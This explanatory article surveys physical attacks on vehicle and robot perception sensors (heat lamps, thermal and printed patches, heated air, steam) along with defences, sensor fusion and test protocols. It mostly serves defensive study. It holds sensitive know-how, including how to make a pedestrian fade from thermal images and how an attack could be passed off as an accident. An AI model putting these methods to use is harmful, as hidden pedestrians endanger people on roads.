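A thermal camera would show most printed patches as a nearly even surface, and it would still show the warm head and limbs of a person behind a small patch. A colour camera would likewise still show a person wearing thermal patches. An attacker can instead use a design that works on both cameras, such as the heated clothing or the combination of printed fabric and aluminium film.

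The heat lamp doesn't alter a colour image, so in daylight a colour camera would still show the pedestrian who had faded from the thermal image, and would show an empty road where the thermal image contained a false figure. At night the colour image may be too dark to show whether the thermal image is wrong. Aaryan and Zhou warn that driving systems often give thermal detections more weight in the dark, so a false thermal signal can determine the result.

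Heated air can distort images from both kinds of camera, but a second camera can still help against it because two cameras rarely look through the same air. If they are mounted 30 cm apart and look at the same distant object, a plume 20 cm wide and 1 m ahead can lie in front of only one of them. Objects would then appear to shift in one view and not in the other, which normal movement can't explain. A wider plume would still distort each view differently, because the air varies over a few centimetres.

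### Can software flag it in the image?

The lamp is the easiest of the four to detect. In the Boson's raw images, people had pixel values of about 7,000 to 7,500, while an object at 80 °C reached about 9,500. A lamp at 240 °C stands out even more, and a simple temperature limit would detect it.

The limit would also flag harmless objects. Bhupathiraju and colleagues checked their equalization method on 565 images with harmless heat sources, which make up about 15% of the collection's test set, so an alarm could sound at least that often without any attack. If one hot object in 10,000 were malicious, nearly every alarm would come from a harmless object. The alarm would therefore be poor at identifying attackers, but it would still work well for protecting the image, because the camera can apply the same correction to a lamp and an exhaust pipe.

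Prints are harder for software to detect because their brightness can be normal. One approach is to check whether the output makes sense over time. Xie and colleagues tested their umbrella patterns on stored video against PercepGuard, which checks whether a tracked box changes shape and position as a person's would. It flagged 60.7% of attacks, but only 2.8% after the team redesigned the patterns to keep the box human-like.

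VOGUES, which compares the tracker with a separate person detector and checks the person's posture, did better, flagging 88.8% of the original attacks and 52.4% of the redesigned ones. However, it also flagged a plain umbrella 66.3% of the time, so it was reacting more to the person being partly hidden than to the attack. The team didn't test the redesigned patterns on the commercial drones.

Thermal patches fall between the lamp and the printed patch in how easy they are to detect. Their temperatures are ordinary, so a temperature limit wouldn't detect them, but square cold blocks on a warm body are unusual. A program could look for these blocks, but it might also flag bags, belts and wet clothes.

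A fixed camera can detect heated air by comparing frames, because the air makes still objects such as buildings and signs appear to waver. Even the sub-pixel shift from a plume near a wide-angle lens is large enough to measure. Detection would be harder on a moving car, where vibration and the changing view also shift the image.

### Is a natural-looking disturbance harder to detect?

A disturbance that looks like haze, fog or a dirty lens may not suggest an attack, but a well-designed system should still detect that its view is poor and slow down, wait or request help. A printed patch leaves the rest of the scene sharp, so the system may miss the object with no sign that the result is unreliable.

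In the aerial tests, simulated weather without a patch lowered the detector's mean average precision from 56.2% to 34.2%. An operator who sees fog in an image has good reason to distrust a count of the cars in it. A roof patch lowered the score much further on clear images, where the operator would have no such reason.

Looking natural helps an attack get past a person who is asked to spot it, if the imitation is good. The umbrella was more convincing than the simulated cloud in *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, which most viewers judged to be artificial. Looking natural offers little protection against software that measures image quality, because such software can detect a bad picture whatever the cause.

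An attacker could also aim to make the system cautious. A delivery robot that stops whenever the air shimmers is safe but easy to obstruct. Heated air would work better for stopping the robot than for hiding a chosen object from it, because stopping it doesn't require a particular distortion.

### Could an attacker claim it was an accident?

An optimised print is the hardest of these attacks to pass off as innocent once an investigator has it. The investigator can run pictures of it through a detector and compare the results with those for random patterns of the same size. A large difference, like that between the 73% and 29% reductions in objectness score, would suggest that someone had designed the print to mislead the software. The test would be less conclusive if the investigator didn't know which model the attacker had used.

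Unlike a printed patch, a plain heat lamp contains no adversarial pattern, and it has many legitimate uses. Its position might raise suspicion, but proving intent would require other evidence. A human-shaped heat source or a wearable panel with 81 separately controlled temperatures would be much harder to explain as an accident. Hot air leaves no object apart from its source, which might be a barbecue, a generator or a patio heater.

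Bhupathiraju and colleagues at the University of Florida note that heat sources already in the surroundings can trigger the same camera faults as a lamp. They name sunlight, vehicle tailpipes and motorcycle exhausts as possible causes, and suggest that larger hot parts could affect cameras from further away than their small lamp.

An exhaust cooler than the lamp can also make a pedestrian fade. In the earlier example of linear equalization, an exhaust at 120 °C would cut the contrast between the pedestrian and the wall from 106 shades to 17. This assumes the camera uses a nearly linear conversion and the exhaust fills enough pixels to register at its full temperature.

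How hot an object looks to a thermal camera also depends on its emissivity. Polished metal with an emissivity of 0.1, at 80 °C in surroundings at 20 °C, looks like an ideal radiator at about 28 °C. A rusty or painted pipe at the same temperature would look far hotter, so an old exhaust is more likely to disturb the image than a new, shiny one.

Sunlit surfaces could cause the calibration fault. On the T2S, a source half a metre away had to reach at least 60 °C to leave a measurable dark patch. On a 30 °C day, a dark painted panel would reach 84 °C if it absorbed 810 watts of sunlight per square metre and lost 15 watts per square metre from its front for each degree above the air temperature. If its back lost heat equally well, it would reach 57 °C. A dark vehicle in summer could therefore be near or above the threshold.

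The hot object must also stay in the same part of the image, as a lorry's hot exhaust can when a car waits behind it. The resulting patch would be shaped like a pipe rather than a person, so accidental heat seems more likely to hide a real pedestrian than to create a convincing false one.

Steam from a vent can hide a pedestrian even when the camera's processing works correctly, and the vent's metal grille can act as a hot object, like an exhaust.

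### Tests and real incidents

All the results compared here come from researchers' tests, so they can't show how often anyone attempts these attacks or how often an exhaust causes a missed pedestrian. The same limit applies to a 2026 experiment on security cameras, which it4sec's *Hacking wireless security cameras with a laser* summarises. Researchers used a laser to trigger false motion alerts on 15 wireless cameras, including Ring and Blink models, from as far as 120 m. The laser heated a tiny spot in front of each camera's motion sensor, which reacts to changes in heat and doesn't form an image. The experiment shows that concentrated heat can work from a long distance, but not that a laser could make a detector miss a person.

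Real incidents would also be hard to identify afterwards. A crash report might record only that the system failed to detect a pedestrian. To find out why, investigators would need the thermal images from before equalization, which would show whether the pedestrian was still warmer than the background and how hot the brightest object was. To recognise a false shape left by calibration, they would also need images from several minutes earlier, when the heat source was still in view.

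## What protects a system, and do other sensors help?

Software can remove much of the shimmer from a video by comparing frames, but it works best when neither the camera nor the scene moves. Detectors resist thermal patches better after training on pictures of partly covered people. Heat lamps need a different defense, such as the corrections inside the camera that Bhupathiraju and colleagues proposed. Adding a radar helps against hot air, steam and smoke, but a lidar can mistake steam for a person.

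### How restoration separates tilt from blur

Turbulence pushes each point of a picture back and forth around its true position, and restoration software takes advantage of this. In GSTurb, Du and colleagues begin with the tilt. The software chooses one frame as a reference and measures how far each point has moved between that frame and every other one. If turbulence has displaced a point by d₀ in the reference frame and by d_t in frame t, the average of the N measured movements is

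(1/N) Σ (d_t − d₀) ≈ −d₀

because the displacements d_t largely cancel over many frames. The result tells the software how far to move the point back.

In one test, this step raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how closely a picture matches a clean one, from 30.35 to 37.73 decibels. Every 10-decibel gain means a tenfold drop in mean squared error, so the correction removed a little over 80% of that error.

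Next, a network estimates the blur in each area of 16 × 16 pixels as a mixture of 101 standard shapes. The software then builds the picture from many small, soft-edged spots and adjusts them until the picture, with the estimated blur applied, matches the recorded frames.

On simulated turbulence, GSTurb reached 23.66 decibels with one frame, 26.61 with ten and 27.67 with 50, so going from one frame to ten brought nearly three-quarters of the gain. The method handles only still scenes. The paper gives no computing time, but the software has to adjust its spots for each new scene, which is probably much slower than running a trained network once.

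The displacements never cancel completely. With N independent patterns of turbulence, about 1/√N of the random tilt remains, or 14% for 50 patterns. But 50 frames at 30 frames per second last only 1.7 seconds. If the pattern changes every 83 milliseconds, as in the set-up of Huang and colleagues, those frames capture about 20 patterns, and 22% of the tilt remains. Some of the warm patches over the inspection lamp that Tech Briefs describes lasted 800 milliseconds. At that rate, the frames capture only about two patterns, and 71% of the tilt remains. The distortion from a plume's average shape does not cancel at all.

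A fan beside the lens can help where software can't, by mixing or removing the hot air there, but it has no effect on a plume 10 m down the road.

### The cost of waiting for more frames

Many restoration methods need later frames to correct the current one, so they add a delay however fast the computer is. *High-Quality and Efficient Turbulence Mitigation with Events* reports a delay of 1.56 seconds for DATUM, a leading restoration network, and 0.76 seconds for another, MambaTM. A car at 40 km/h travels about 17 m during the first delay and 8 m during the second.

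The paper's own method, EHETM, cuts the delay to 0.16 seconds, or 1.8 m of travel. It adds an event camera, whose pixels record changes in brightness as soon as they happen. Shimmer moves an edge back and forth, so the pixels along it record brightening and darkening in turn, while a moving object leaves a continuous trail. With this extra information, EHETM needs only five ordinary frames. On footage taken through real hot air, it scored 35.17 decibels, compared with 34.89 for DATUM. However, it has difficulty when the camera moves fast, as it would on a vehicle.

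Liu, Zou and Anantrasirichai (2026), in *ReMATF*, avoid the wait by using only the current frame and the previous restored one. Their network takes 8 milliseconds per frame on a powerful graphics card, for images of 480 × 384 pixels. It blends the two pictures:

O_t = M · Ô_t + (1 − M) · O_(t−1)

Ô_t is the first restoration of the current frame, O_(t−1) is the previous output, and M is the weight of the new frame. A smaller M smooths more. If the pattern in each frame were independent of the others, roughly 58% of the jitter would remain with M at 0.5, and 23% with M at 0.1.

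But a small M also delays anything new in the scene. With M at 0.1 everywhere, a pedestrian who stepped into view would appear at 10% strength in the first frame and take seven frames, almost a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second, to pass half strength. ReMATF therefore sets M separately for each pixel and raises it where the picture seems to be moving. A pedestrian's visibility depends on how well the network distinguishes movement from shimmer, so running the detector on the unrestored frame as well would be safer.

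On real footage with moving objects, ReMATF scored 27.84 decibels and its predecessor scored 25.01. This gain is less certain than it looks because Liu and colleagues had no clean version of the footage and compared their output with that of an older restoration method instead. They had also used an earlier version of that method to make the "clean" pictures for their real training clips, so the network may partly have learned to imitate it. Adding those clips to the training raised the score by 2.71 decibels on real footage but by only 0.28 on simulated turbulence, where true clean pictures exist.

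A better-looking picture isn't necessarily easier for a detector to use. In simulated turbulence, Hill and colleagues got better detection by training the restoration network and the detector together than by training them separately.

### Why shimmer averages out and a patch does not

Averaging a hundred frames shrinks the error from shimmer, because each new shimmer pattern produces a different error. It doesn't shrink the error from a patch, which is nearly the same in every frame. If a patch hides a pedestrian seen from a given position, the pedestrian will probably stay hidden in five more frames taken from that position.

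Comparing frames from different distances is more useful against a patch. AdvDisplay's heated panel was much less effective at 5 m than at 2 m, so a system that detected the person holding it at 5 m could keep tracking them if detection failed as they came closer. This would not help if the person first appeared at close range, such as from behind a parked van.

A camera can also compare several views taken at the same instant, without waiting for later frames. In the recordings of Huang and colleagues, combining the views reduced turbulence better than using one view, because only the turbulence differed between them. This check would not reveal a patch, because a patch would look almost the same in every view.

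### Defences against thermal patches

The first defence designed for thermal person detectors changed only the detector's training. In *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023) pasted squares of random size, angle and position onto thermal images. The squares were black, had inverted brightness or contained noise. The detector, YOLOv5, learned to find people despite the squares and to report the squares as a separate class. The table gives its average precision.

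| Patch in the test images | Ordinary training | Training with random squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| Random noise | 0.644 | 0.808 |
| Warming and cooling pastes | 0.362 | 0.764 |

With the defence, the pastes did only slightly more harm than random noise, so most of the remaining loss probably came from covering part of the body. On a second dataset, the defence raised the score from 0.501 to 0.913 against plain patches with computer-chosen shapes and positions. Training took no longer than usual.

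These tests were all digital, and the main set had only 84 images. The paper doesn't state whether the attacker optimised the patches against the newly trained detector. An attacker who did might recover some of the attack's lost effectiveness.

Other defences try to find the patch and remove it from the picture. Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, tested two of these, LGS and ILP, on software that estimates movement between frames of colour video. Both look for areas where brightness changes sharply. LGS darkens those areas, and ILP fills them in from their surroundings.

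Both defences made the estimates worse on ordinary video for all seven programs tested. The average error of GMA, one of the most accurate, rose from 0.61 pixels to 1.39 with ILP and 1.55 with LGS, because the defences also erased real detail. They even made six of the seven less robust to patches. An attacker who knew about the defences could often evade them with a patch with a smooth pattern.

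A defence doesn't have to harm normal performance, though. With their defence, Strack and colleagues' detector scored 0.936 instead of 0.920 on one collection of unaltered images and 0.981 instead of 0.982 on the other. The defence changes what the detector learns and leaves the picture alone. The damage in the other study came from erasing parts of the picture, and newer in-painting models may erase less or fill gaps more accurately.

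Looking for sharp edges seems especially unsuitable for thermal images, where a warm person's outline is often the sharpest edge and a heated patch is smooth. In-painting would repair the image if a small cold patch sat in the middle of someone's chest, because the software would fill it in from the warm clothing around it. But if the patch is as wide as the body, the software might fill it with background and finish hiding the person.

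### Lidar, exhaust and steam

Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, and clean hot air barely affects that measurement at driving distances. The 100 °C plume from the earlier worked example, 1 m from the sensor, would move the laser spot on a target 20 m away by about 4 mm and change the measured distance by about 0.01 mm. Refraction matters more to surveyors, who can get errors of several decimetres when they scan mountainsides from a kilometre or more away.

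Steam disrupts lidar much more because its droplets reflect the pulse. *All Weather Perception* (2016) reports that an autonomous car's lidar picked up strong echoes from exhaust and street steam, which cameras could barely record. When the car in front drove off at a green light, its exhaust drifted behind it, and the software grouped the echoes into one object the size of a person and another the size of a car.

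*Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter for exhaust clouds. It searches within 2 m of the back of each vehicle for points that reflect weakly and float above the ground. It also stores the locations where it found exhaust for 7.5 seconds, so it can recognise a cloud after the vehicle has left. On 1,380 scans of city traffic, 92% of the points it marked were exhaust, and it found 75% of all exhaust points.

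In that test, the filter used the exact position of every vehicle, which people had labelled by hand. On a second collection, which had no continuous recordings, it found 37% of exhaust points when it used hand-labelled vehicle positions and 26% to 30% when it used an object detector instead. It also searches only near vehicles and near exhaust it has already found, so it would probably not remove steam that someone released elsewhere beside the road.

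Exhaust and street steam interfere by accident. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied clouds as a deliberate attack in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*. They sprayed water mist and released smoke around a real car, scanned it with lidar, and trained a network to generate similar clouds, which they added to stored driving data. The attack succeeded against six of the detectors 86% to 95% of the time with mist and 76% to 91% of the time with smoke.

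The attack was therefore digital, although the generated clouds imitated real ones. The simulation also kept only the nearest point in each direction, so a single droplet could erase the part of the car behind it. Some real lidars record several echoes from one pulse and can detect both the droplet and the car. *Fog-FWL* (2026) found that ordinary processing discards most echoes from objects in dense fog, and proposed recovering them from the full recorded signal. The same approach might recover objects behind steam.

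### Ultrasonic sensors and radar

Ultrasonic sensors, which cars use for parking, time the echo of a sound pulse. Heating air from 20 °C to 100 °C raises the speed of sound by 13%, from 343 m/s to 387 m/s, but changes the speed of light by only about 0.006%. If all the air between the sensor and a wall 2 m away were at 50 °C, a sensor calibrated for 20 °C would measure the distance as 1.90 m.

A narrow plume changes the distance reading less, but it could bend the sound enough for the echo to miss the sensor. The 20 cm plume at 100 °C would shorten the reading by only about 2 cm, but its edge would bend the sound by about 25 degrees, according to the same formula used for light. These figures are calculations, not test results, and the formula is rough at such large angles.

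Moving air changes the measured distance less than heat does. A 10 m/s wind along the path speeds the pulse up in one direction and slows it down in the other, so the reading changes by less than 0.1%. A jet of compressed air could be more of a problem because escaping air hisses at ultrasonic frequencies, which is how leak detectors find it, and the hiss could drown out a faint echo.

Radar is the most useful addition against hot air and steam. A 77 GHz car radar uses waves about 4 mm long, far larger than smoke particles or steam droplets, so most of the signal passes through. Dry hot air bends these waves about as much as it bends light. The plume in the worked example would bend them by about 0.013 degrees, far less than the smallest difference in direction that car radars can typically distinguish, which is about 1 degree or more.

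Measurements from fires support this. *Rangefinding in Fire Smoke Environments* compares eleven sensors, including cameras, lidars and two sonar systems, in dense cool smoke and in thin hot smoke. Radar and thermal cameras did best in both. The tests covered accidental interference, not deliberate attempts to mislead the radar. Radar also shows the shape of an object poorly, so it may confirm that something is ahead without showing that it is a person.

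### Heating a visible-light camera

Heat frees electrons inside an image sensor, and the sensor counts them as if light had freed them. This dark current typically doubles with every 7 °C or so of warming. A pixel that collected 10 such electrons per second at 25 °C would collect about 520 at 65 °C. At that rate, a 5-millisecond daylight exposure would collect fewer than three, in a pixel that can hold thousands. A 33-millisecond night exposure would collect about 17, which could obscure detail in a dark coat.

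An attacker would have to heat the camera itself, which a small lamp several metres away can't do. At 5 m, the terrarium lamp from the tests on thermal cameras would deliver about 0.4 watts per square metre, while direct sunlight delivers up to 1,000. A hot day or the camera's own electronics are therefore more likely to heat it.

### When combining sensors fails

A second sensor helps only if the system gives it enough weight. Suppose a system takes a weighted average of two cameras' confidence that a pedestrian is present, and reports one if the average is above 0.5. A heat lamp has cut the thermal camera's confidence to 0.05, while the colour camera's is 0.90. If the thermal camera has a weight of 0.3 by day, the average is 0.65 and the system reports the pedestrian. If its weight is 0.8 at night, the average is 0.22 and the system misses the pedestrian. Real fusion networks are more complicated,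 but the lamp's simulated effects misled both models that Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested.

The system could instead report anything that either sensor detects. An attacker would then have to fool both sensors to hide a person, but only one to create a false obstacle. Requiring both sensors to agree would make false obstacles harder to create, but would let an attacker hide a person by fooling only one sensor. A better option is to change the weight given to each sensor when there is evidence of a fault, for example by trusting the thermal camera less while its raw data contain an object far hotter than a person.

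That evidence isn't always available. A thermal camera can show the heater that is distorting a colour image, but it can't show the plume. *Understanding Fire Through* (2026) notes the same limit for robots near fires. If the heater were out of view, the thermal image might give no warning.

One disturbance can also affect several sensors at once. A dense cloud of steam hides a pedestrian from colour and thermal cameras and gives the lidar a false object at the same place. The data from all three sensors would then support the same wrong conclusion, and only the radar data would be likely to contradict it.

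### Tests a developer could run

A useful test changes one thing at a time. In a laser experiment in *Scheimpflug cameras for range-resolved observations of the atmospheric effects on laser propagation* (2025), a fan blew warm air across the beam while a camera recorded a target 15 m away. When the fan stopped, the movement in the image dropped sharply. Everything else stayed the same, so the recording shows the fan's effect on the image.

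The table applies this idea to the disturbances that matter for vehicles and robots. Its distances are starting points, and a developer should add the longest distance at which the system must react.

| Disturbance | Positions | Matched clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Hot air, with the heater out of view | 1 m from the camera, halfway, and 1 m from the target | Same fan with the heating off |
| Hot lamp or exhaust in view | 2, 5 and 20 m from the camera | Same object, cold |
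| Thermal patch in wind of 0, 2 and 5 m/s | 2 to 20 m from the camera | Same patch switched off, and with a random pattern |
| Steam | 5 and 10 m from the sensors | Steam off |
| Warm air in front of an ultrasonic sensor | Wall at 1 and 2 m | Same airflow, unheated |

Keeping the heater out of view in the first test separates the bending of light from the effect of a hot object on the thermal camera's processing. In the lamp test, the cameras should keep their factory settings and record for several minutes after the lamp is gone, in case it leaves a false shape behind.

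*Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel* (2023) shows how to compare different sensors fairly. Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka put a colour camera, a thermal camera, a laser scanner and a radar side by side. They placed ten targets 15 to 66 m away, with black and white squares for the colour camera and discs heated to about 40 °C for the thermal camera. Before lighting the fire, they measured the whole scene with the laser scanner. They used hot smoke because cold smoke rises and spreads differently.

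The tunnel tests also had practical problems. Firefighters walking through repeatedly blocked the targets. The thermal camera's frame rate fell from about five frames per second to fewer than two, and the sensors' clocks were not synchronized. Someone had to start and stop the radar by hand, which was impossible in the thickest smoke, so there are no radar data for the most interesting minutes. Automatic recording and a shared clock would have prevented most of these problems.

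Developers should score a system by comparing each disturbed run with a matching run without the disturbance, counting missed objects, false objects and distance errors separately. They should count independent runs, not video frames. Even if a system misses no pedestrians in 60 independent runs, its true miss rate could be as high as about 5%. To tell a miss rate of 20% from a normal rate of 5% with reasonable confidence, a developer would need about 75 runs with the disturbance and 75 without.
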